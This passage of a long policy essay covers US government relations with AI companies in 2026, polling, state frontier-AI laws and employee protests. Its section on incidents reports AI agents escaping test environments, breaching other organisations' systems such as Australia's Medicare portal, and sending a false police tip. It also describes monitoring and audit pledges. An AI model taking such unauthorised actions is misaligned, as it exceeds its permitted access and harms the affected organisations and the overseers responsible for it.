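The department took longer to remove Claude than it had planned. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael told reporters the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, relayed the BBC's finding on 5 October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The department had aimed to stop by the end of August, but Claude was embedded in too many systems.

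ChatGPT and xAI's Grok replaced Claude in Palantir's Maven system, so the project that Google's engineers had rejected now runs on models from other well-known companies. Both also joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that Maven users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had an obvious interest in describing the change as an improvement.

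One official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official blamed the government's tools more than its models, because GenAI.mil could not run agents or work inside an email inbox at the time.

Not all of the rivals welcomed how they had gained this business. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did some OpenAI and Google employees, in a personal capacity, as well as retired senior officers and former heads of the armed services. A company that replaces Anthropic today could face the same treatment if it quarrels with a later administration.

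The rest of the government kept working with the company. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, its model for finding security flaws, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to use it, according to press reports that Lin cites. Two months later the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on Mythos's successor. Within half a year, different parts of the government had excluded Anthropic, restricted it and taken its help. As of the beginning of December 2026, Anthropic had lost its military business, Lin's ruling protected it from the wider bans, and the full appeals court had not announced whether it would rehear the case.

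### Shares, nationalisation and a private warning

A government can also tie a company to itself by owning part of it. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, the only American company that makes advanced processors in its own factories. It paid with $8.9 billion it had already awarded to Intel for building factories and for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gave it little formal control. Intel still warned investors that government ownership could hurt its sales abroad, which made up 76% of its revenue. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, a rare earths company, and guaranteed a minimum price for its output.

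Both companies needed public money for expensive factories, so the government could ask for shares in return. The leading AI developers can raise far larger sums from private investors. Anthropic's share sale and placement brought in more than 13 times what the government paid for its Intel stake, so an offer the size of the Intel investment would give officials little influence over the company.

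Some writers expect the state to go much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would run a project to build artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought the arrangement was more likely to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin than formal nationalisation. Supporters of a central project argue that private laboratories cannot protect their model weights from foreign spies, and that a single project would not have to cut corners to beat domestic competitors. The main argument against it is that it would concentrate power. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) concludes that this danger outweighs the likely benefits, because rival companies at least check one another, and whoever controlled a single project might face no such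 check.

The government would also face practical obstacles to taking over an AI company. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion at the valuation in its share sale. The engineers could resign. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) therefore argued that the government was more likely to gain control piece by piece, through contracts, security rules and oversight. The events of 2026 look more like this gradual approach, although the officials involved seem to have been improvising.

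The companies also report findings to the government unasked. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI issued a *Joint Statement on Recent Advances in Cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption methods that protect the internet. They had told the US government before issuing the statement. They did not name the methods affected or explain how to attack them, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer encryption standards.

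The NSA once had to negotiate with academics to see their cryptography papers before publication. In this case, two private companies gave the government advance notice of something its codebreakers would value. The warning helps defend American networks, but it could also help the NSA read the messages of anyone slower to switch, if the government knows enough about the methods to use them. Neither use requires a defence contract, and one of the companies was suing the Pentagon at the time. Counting contracts would therefore miss some of the closest cooperation between AI companies and the security services.

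### Who sold and who refused

Leung correctly predicted that the state would want these companies for defence and that they would disagree about it, but she was wrong about which ones would sell. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the most recognisable companies in the world, all now do defence work. Less famous contractors such as Palantir and Anduril have done well, as she expected, but partly by building the famous companies' models into their own products.

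Her explanation does not fit Anthropic either. She thought exposure to public opinion would make companies refuse. Anthropic earns most of its money by selling to businesses, which ought to make it less exposed than OpenAI or Google, with their hundreds of millions of individual users. Its founders' convictions and their control of the company probably explain more. With a majority of the votes, the founders were free to offend a customer and upset investors. Even so, Anthropic never refused defence work as such, and it accepted offensive cyber operations and intelligence analysis. The companies disagree about the conditions of sale, a much narrower dispute than the one in 2018.

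In 2024 and 2025 most of the developers volunteered for defence work, and the government needed only to offer contracts and encouragement. It turned to threats in 2026, but these failed in their immediate aim because Anthropic did not give way. The threats may have discouraged other companies from asking for similar terms, but Hegseth had told Amodei before carrying out any of them that the other suppliers had never raised such concerns. If that was true, the Pentagon had already got most of what it wanted through competition.

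Even so, companies now risk more by refusing defence work. When Google left Maven, it gave up a small contract and drew some criticism from officials. Anthropic lost its military customers, faced a government-wide ban and spent most of a year in court. It could withstand this because its other business was growing so fast, and it still sold shares at one of the highest valuations in history. A smaller developer that relied on defence contractors for much of its revenue would have found it very hard to refuse.

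## Public concern, incidents and the rules on advanced AI

Voters played little part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Leung's argument depends on them in other cases, because rivalry alone gives a government little reason to tell its own companies how to build AI safely. Public concern can restrict AI companies only if people are worried, their worry affects votes or campaigns, and lawmakers act on it. There is strong evidence that people are worried, but much weaker evidence that their worry affects elections or what lawmakers do.

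### What Americans tell pollsters

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) that 50% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 52% in August 2023. Most of the increase came in the first year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the share then barely changed for two years.

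People can be concerned about AI without wanting it regulated, so Pew also asked about regulation directly. In August 2024 it asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI or that it would go too far. About 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". The question did not mention any drawbacks of regulation. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, asked 3,128 adults a question that did. Their report, *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025), found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans favoured the rules.

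In a nationwide Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September 2026, some 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). People can worry about companies' efforts without wanting a new law. Support for slowing AI is closer to a policy preference, but it leaves open who should slow it.

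Poll results on particular bills depend heavily on the wording of the question. When California was debating an AI safety bill in 2024, a group that favoured it published polls showing large majorities in support, while a poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found more opponents than supporters. Few respondents probably knew much about the bill beyond the pollster's summary. General questions about AI regulation are better evidence, and the answers consistently show that most Americans would accept more regulation than they have.

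### Whether talk of a race changes minds

Rivalry with China could cancel out public concern about AI if people stopped wanting rules once China was mentioned. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports an early experiment related to this, from a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents in the treatment groups read a short article with a nationalist message, a warning about the dangers of an arms race or an appeal to common humanity. All respondents then rated their agreement with two statements: that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race.

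The articles did little to change people's answers, except that those who had read about the dangers of an arms race were less keen on military investment. Many people agreed with both statements, although the researchers had worded them as competing choices. In the same survey, 82% thought that AI and robots needed careful management.

This is only indirect evidence about regulation, because neither statement in the experiment concerned rules for companies. It is also old, dating from 2018, when few respondents had ever used a language model. But the Gallup survey suggests that the combination of views has lasted. About eight in ten of its respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and about as many wanted safety rules even if they slowed development. Gallup's question about slower development did not mention China. Support for safety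 rules might well fall if the question said that Chinese companies would take the lead, but neither survey tested that.

### From worry to votes

Through 2025, hardly anyone mentioned AI or technology when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. A voter who favours AI regulation but chooses candidates based on prices, immigration or healthcare gives politicians little reason to confront the industry.

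Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and people can blame a particular building for a higher bill. In November 2025 two Democrats won seats on the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities, after a campaign about rising power bills in which data centres were a major issue. In September 2026 The Straits Times described local opposition to data centres as a political challenge for Republicans in the November midterm elections. President Trump responded by promising that technology companies would make "massive contributions to communities", but he still supported rapid construction.

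Opposition to data centres looks more like opposition to nuclear power stations than like worry about AI models. A data centre has neighbours, and its owner usually needs local permits. A campaign against a data centre may slow a company down, but it won't make the company test its models more carefully.

Campaign donations also work against regulation, or at least help AI companies get their views heard. According to The Straits Times, some of the biggest individual donations in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. These donations don't prove influence, but no group of voters worried about AI has comparable access to the White House.

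### The 2023 order and its repeal

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was the first general federal rule on frontier models. A developer had to report to the Commerce Department if it was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The developer had to describe how it protected the model's weights and hand over the results of safety tests, but it did not need permission to release the model. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports, but it never completed that rule.

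Public worry had risen sharply in the months before the order. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden, too, had been alarmed by fake images and cloned voices, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had added to his worry. The White House warned in the order that irresponsible use of AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

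But most of the order did not restrict companies. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the order as applying mainly to the government. On discrimination and jobs, which are closer to everyday worries, Biden mostly instructed federal agencies. The reporting duty was aimed at models that might escape human control or help people make weapons or carry out powerful cyberattacks, and Biden based it on the Defense Production Act. The main legal duty on developers therefore came from security concerns. That may be partly because the Act, a defence statute, gave Biden no similar power over hiring software.

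President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His party had promised this in its 2024 platform, saying the order hindered innovation. The election can explain the repeal, although few people based their vote on AI. Concern in Pew's surveys was about the same before and after the repeal, so a change in public opinion cannot explain it.

### California and New York

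State legislators have no intelligence agencies to brief them and no responsibility for competing with China, so their laws are a better place to look for the effect of public concern.

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 they would also have needed an outside audit every year. The legislature passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law based on a model's size and cost could give people "a false sense of security" about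 smaller models.

In 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It drops the audits and the ban on risky releases, and relies on disclosure instead. All developers above the 10²⁶ threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model, protect employees who raise concerns, and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

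New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The legislature had passed a version that would have banned releases with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new state office will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Pillsbury mentions other state laws on frontier models and a draft federal bill that would temporarily override some of them.

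Security officials had little influence on these laws, and it is unclear whether voters had much more. Advocacy groups worried about catastrophic risk sponsored the 2024 bill. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and the 2025 law drew on their report. Hochul justified New York's law partly by complaining that the federal government "lags behind". A majority of the public favoured regulation and few people strongly opposed it, which probably made it safe for legislators to vote for these bills, but the pressure to write them came from specialists. The companies were then influential enough to weaken both bills, and voters did not noticeably punish either governor for allowing it.

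### Early access to models

The Trump administration opposed AI regulation in 2025 but partly changed its position in spring 2026. The legal news site Mondaq attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws without help, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) also attributes it to Mythos. Officials prepared an order under which companies would give the government 90 days' access to advanced models before release.

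President Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but postponed the ceremony. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, attributes the delay to concern that the order could hurt American competitiveness. Defense One also reported that the industry had complained of overregulation. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) contrasted the quiet signing with the cancelled ceremony.

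The final text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to set up a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

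Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer a week of access and still take part. The period ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Defense One described the period less precisely, as 30 days of access before public release.

The order binds federal agencies, which had 30 or 60 days for most of their tasks, but not companies. It doesn't authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Agencies keep whatever powers other laws give them, so this is narrower than the ban on licensing that Defense One described. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Secretary used one of those powers, export control, to take two of Anthropic's models off the market. RUSI calls the episode a reminder that the government can command what companies now offer voluntarily. It adds that a company that the government has just come to see as a supply-chain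 risk is in a poor position to refuse, and that early access may help a developer win contracts.

The stated reasons for the June order were almost entirely about security and competition. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. Three days later, Trump issued a memorandum to make the best frontier models widely available to national security staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift since Biden's order from safety (such as whether a model follows human values) to security (such as protection from cyberattacks).

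The same analysis identifies several weaknesses. A major developer could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. Storing details of the models and their flaws on government systems could also attract hackers. The Treasury, which leads a new clearinghouse for software flaws, had not asked for money to run it in the next fiscal year. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the AI caucus in Congress, criticizing what companies could still release.

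Security officials clearly influenced this order, although not enough to keep the 90 days. The public's influence is hard to find. A classified test is a poor way to reassure voters, because they cannot learn the threshold or see the results. European regulators, by contrast, can demand access to models under published law.

### The incidents of 2026

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which their AI systems got into computers they were not supposed to reach. Most of these cases involved agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software and websites themselves.

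The best-known case began in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Nextgov, a news site about government technology, reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data from two American agencies, the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

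Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported four similar cases at Anthropic, in which Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. In October the company disclosed more cases, including one from July in which a small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Anthropic said the overall effects were minimal, but it suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

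No law seems to have required the companies to tell the public about most of this. California's reporting duty covers a model that escapes its developer's control if it causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into a foreign data portal that hurt nobody probably fits neither description, because legislators wrote the law with disasters in mind.

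Perhaps for the same reason, the incidents caused less public alarm than the accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody had to leave home, and many people learned of an intrusion only months after it ended, from a company's own account. The September poll followed several of these disclosures, but we cannot tell from it how much they added to existing worries.

### A pledge at the White House

On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told federal agencies that day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord.

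Mascellino describes four layers of checks in the Accord. Each company should monitor its models, during both training and use, for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should also assess it. A committee of independent board members should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

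Nobody can enforce these promises in court. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does allow that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

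The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the government's AI task force met the six companies. According to the resulting White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

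The company also hires the auditor, who reports to its board, and sets the standards it promises to meet. Auditors of company accounts have a similar conflict of interest, but they work to common accounting standards and can face penalties if they approve false figures. Even so, outside audits go beyond what California's law requires. The bill that Newsom vetoed exactly two years earlier included them, and the companies have now promised to have them, though they face no fine for breaking that promise.

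Public concern is a more plausible explanation for the Accord than for the June order. The Accord came nine days after the Reuters/Ipsos poll ended and five weeks before the midterm elections, and Trump presented it to reporters as "a form of protection". The promise about unintended hacking also matches what the companies had been disclosing. But the Accord deals with hacking, biology and chemistry, which mainly concern security officials, and does little about jobs, children or electricity bills.

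Security officials are also prominent in carrying it out. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, is a vice chair. Security officials do not control the task force alone, since another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, comes from consumer protection and competition policy. According to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026), the task force has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

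### One alarming event

The main American measures on frontier models do not fit well with Leung's expectation that a frightening failure or misuse usually comes before tighter rules.

| Measure | Date | Effect on companies | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting order | October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Binding | Rapid spread of ChatGPT and rising concern |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | None | Campaign by AI safety groups |
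| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Binding | Veto of SB 1047 and an expert report |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Binding from January 2027 | California's law |
| Federal early-access order | June 2026 | Voluntary | Models with strong hacking abilities |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Voluntary | Breaches by AI agents |

The binding measures came without a major accident, while the incidents of 2026 led to a voluntary pledge. Newsom had argued for acting early, agreeing with the bill's author in his 2024 veto message that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The June order followed the emergence of a new ability, rather than a failure or misuse, and that ability mostly alarmed officials. The export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later were binding and followed a specific scare, a private report from Amazon's researchers that the public heard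 about only after the government had acted.

Leung's claim about shocking events has two good defenses. First, nothing has happened yet on the scale she had in mind, so the claim has not had a proper test. Second, governments need time to respond. Congress took about half a year to tighten the satellite rules after the scandal of April 1998, and only about three months have passed since the Medicare breach became public. If Congress turned the Accord into law in 2027, the sequence would look much more like the one she described, but the binding state laws would still need another explanation because they came first.

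Her claim fits cases of harm to identifiable people better. In 2024 and 2025, parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI, alleging that chatbots had contributed to their teenage children's suicides. In October 2025 California passed a law on companion chatbots, which are products designed to act as friends or partners. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be children, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Newsom cited "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people when he signed it.

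Congress reacted similarly to fake sexual images. Teenage girls whose classmates had made such pictures of them campaigned for the Take It Down Act. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. The same Congress has not passed a general safety law for frontier models.

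In both cases legislators could meet the victims or their parents. They could also write a rule against a particular harm without deciding how a company should train its models. Security officials had little to do with either law, and the rules placed very little burden on the largest developers.

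## Employees and researchers as a check on companies

An AI company's staff can object to its plans before it acts, while voters usually learn about them afterwards. Leung predicted in 2019 that researchers would lose influence, although Google's engineers had just pressured the company into leaving Project Maven. Most of the evidence since then concerns company employees rather than the academic researchers in her model.

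AI researchers objected to military work long before Maven. In the 1980s, as Leung recounts, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Pentagon programme to develop AI for the armed forces. The group argued that AI was least suitable where the stakes were high and the uncertainty extreme. The Pentagon, which paid for much of the field's research at the time, went ahead.

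### Why a company might give way

A threat to resign works best if the company can't easily replace the employees making it and they have somewhere else to go. In 2018, AI specialists were scarce enough to be hard to replace. Finding somewhere else to go is harder, because only a few companies can afford the computing power to train a frontier model. Someone who leaves one of these companies on principle usually has to join another with much the same customers or give up that kind of research.

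OpenAI's staff met both conditions in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the computing power they needed to continue their work. Altman was back within five days. His dismissal had also put a lucrative sale of employees' shares at risk, so employees had a financial reason to want him back as well as loyalty to him.

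People who leave can have a large effect if they raise money. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. They have probably changed the industry more than any petition has, but as owners and competitors rather than as staff. By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, and a single resignation matters less in a company of that size. Automation could weaken the staff's position faster than the growing supply of researchers that Leung expected, because a company whose models do most of its research loses less when people leave.

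Staff can also obstruct a project from inside. Google's managers had been using searches from a Chinese website the company owned to develop Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. They had not told the privacy team. According to Leung, the team confronted them and argued that using the searches probably broke Chinese law. The project then lost the data and several groups of engineers. Managers may find a legal objection harder to dismiss than a moral one.

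### Protests against contracts

| Protest | Size | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | More than 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Cancel the contract | Google did not renew it |
| Amazon, facial recognition, 2018 | About 450 signatures | Stop selling it to police and immigration authorities | Amazon refused |
| Microsoft, immigration enforcement, 2018 | More than 100 signatures at first | Cancel the contract | Microsoft refused |
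| Microsoft, Pentagon cloud contract, 2018 | Anonymous letter | Do not bid | Microsoft bid and won |
| Google, Israeli government contract, 2024 | Sit-ins at two offices | Cancel the contract | Google kept it and dismissed about 50 people |
| Google and OpenAI, military use, 2026 | Nearly 900 signatures | Refuse domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing | OpenAI added limits on surveillance |

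Amazon's staff got part of what they wanted two years after they demanded it. In June 2020, after a police officer murdered George Floyd and protests spread across the country, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software for a year, and it later extended the ban indefinitely. The employees' letter may have made the decision easier, but the obvious new pressure came from outside the company.

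Microsoft employees protested over the separation of migrant families at the border. The company's leaders condemned the separations but did not change its contracts with the government. Employees then asked Microsoft to withdraw from the bidding for the Pentagon's cloud contract, as Google had. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, but the Pentagon cancelled it two years later after a legal fight with Amazon.

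Google responded far more harshly to employee protest in 2024 than it had in 2018. Employees objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for Google and Amazon to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April some of them occupied offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said they had disrupted the workplace and the contract did not cover weapons or intelligence work. The dismissals showed that Google no longer feared losing a few dozen employees over a contract, but they don't prove that it would have punished people for signing a letter, which is less disruptive than a sit-in.

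Microsoft also dismissed employees who protested against its work for Israel, but in September 2025 it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, which Microsoft's terms forbade. Microsoft credited the newspaper's reporting. It kept its other Israeli military contracts, which the protesters had wanted it to end.

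In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same two uses as Anthropic. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google. About half of the signatories gave their names. More than 100 of Google's AI employees also wrote to its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic style red lines*. In March, Dean joined more than 30 employees of the two companies in a court brief supporting Anthropic. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the open letter ended with nearly 900 signatures and that OpenAI's head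 of hardware and robotics, Caitlin Kalinowski, had resigned over the company's Pentagon deal.

OpenAI changed its Pentagon deal within days. Altman told staff that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The amendment banned domestic surveillance, including the use of location records and other personal data bought from companies. The National Security Agency and other defence intelligence agencies would need a separate contract change before they could use OpenAI's services. But the amendment did not address autonomous weapons, and lawyers doubted how far anyone could enforce it. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to them.

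The protesters therefore improved the terms of a contract they could not stop. The Pentagon may have accepted the change easily, since it maintained that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans.

The value of the contracts explains some of these outcomes. Maven was a tiny contract for a company of Google's size, while Nimbus was worth far more. Contract value does not explain Microsoft's refusal in the immigration case, because that contract was worth only about $19 million. But Microsoft was a major supplier to the government, and other agencies might have worried about their own contracts if it had let employees veto one.

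Even a successful protest may not stop the work. Nolan reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis that Google gave up. Google also reversed its concession when it dropped its pledge against weapons in 2025. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) flagged the industry's move into military work as an emerging source of harm.

These cases are a poor sample of what employees can do. Disputes often become public after quieter objections have failed, and when a manager drops a project because the staff would hate it, nobody needs to write a petition. Some failures could also be missing from the record, so we can't use it to calculate a success rate. The number of signatures is also a poor measure of power. About 5% of the workforce of Google's parent company supported the Maven letter, and well under 1% supported the 2026 letter. But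 the 2026 letter mainly concerned people who work on AI, and losing a few of them could hurt the company more than losing many other employees.

### What customers changed

Customers protested against OpenAI's Pentagon deal at the same time as its staff. The organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claimed more than 1.5 million participants by 2 March. That figure included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website, according to Euronews' *Cancel ChatGPT AI boycott surges after OpenAI Pentagon military deal* (2026). Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’* reports that the organisers later claimed 2.5 million, while the street protests stayed fairly small.

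App data are better evidence that some customers left. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower cited in IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt*. Anthropic's Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time. But a large percentage rise in uninstalls can involve a small share of users, and someone who deletes an app can keep a subscription or come back.

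The boycott's organisers wanted OpenAI to make a public, legally binding commitment to stay out of domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They got a contract amendment on surveillance but nothing on weapons. OpenAI faced angry staff and customers and bad publicity in the same four days, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them led to the amendment.

Customers have also won a temporary concession on a product. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back after users objected. It retired the model again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). This success is weak evidence that a boycott could make a company give up military work. Keeping an old model available for half a year takes some computing power, but a company that gave up military work would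 lose a customer and perhaps the government's goodwill.

### A demand the leaders shared

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better ones. They asked the US government to help create tools for slowing that development if it became necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026).

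The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, also noted senior executives' support. OpenAI itself endorsed the aim in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and hoped to contribute to government-led work.

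In this letter, the employees put pressure on Washington more than on their employers. They asked the government to prepare for a slowdown that might never come. The companies could easily support this because the employees did not ask any of them to cancel a contract, delay a model or accept a particular limit. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, so even an executive who wants to slow down has a reason to prefer an arrangement that covers rivals too.

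A breach that OpenAI disclosed a week before the letter had also changed the mood among executives. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its own training, and that Altman later said the industry might have to pace development. The letter may have encouraged him to say so, but the breach was a sufficient reason on its own.

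The employees helped put the idea on the agenda, but the government has not yet done what the letter asked. The main federal measure since then, the White House Accord of September, contains promises about monitoring and audits but no mechanism for slowing development.

The resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, may have reached more people than the letter. On 9 September he announced that he was leaving because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post spread widely, and *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention, which grew when chief executives called for a slowdown. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, campaigns on this risk and has an interest in public attention to it. The September poll on slowing AI began eight days after the post, but a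 single poll is not enough to tell whether he changed anyone's mind.

### The statement against Anthropic

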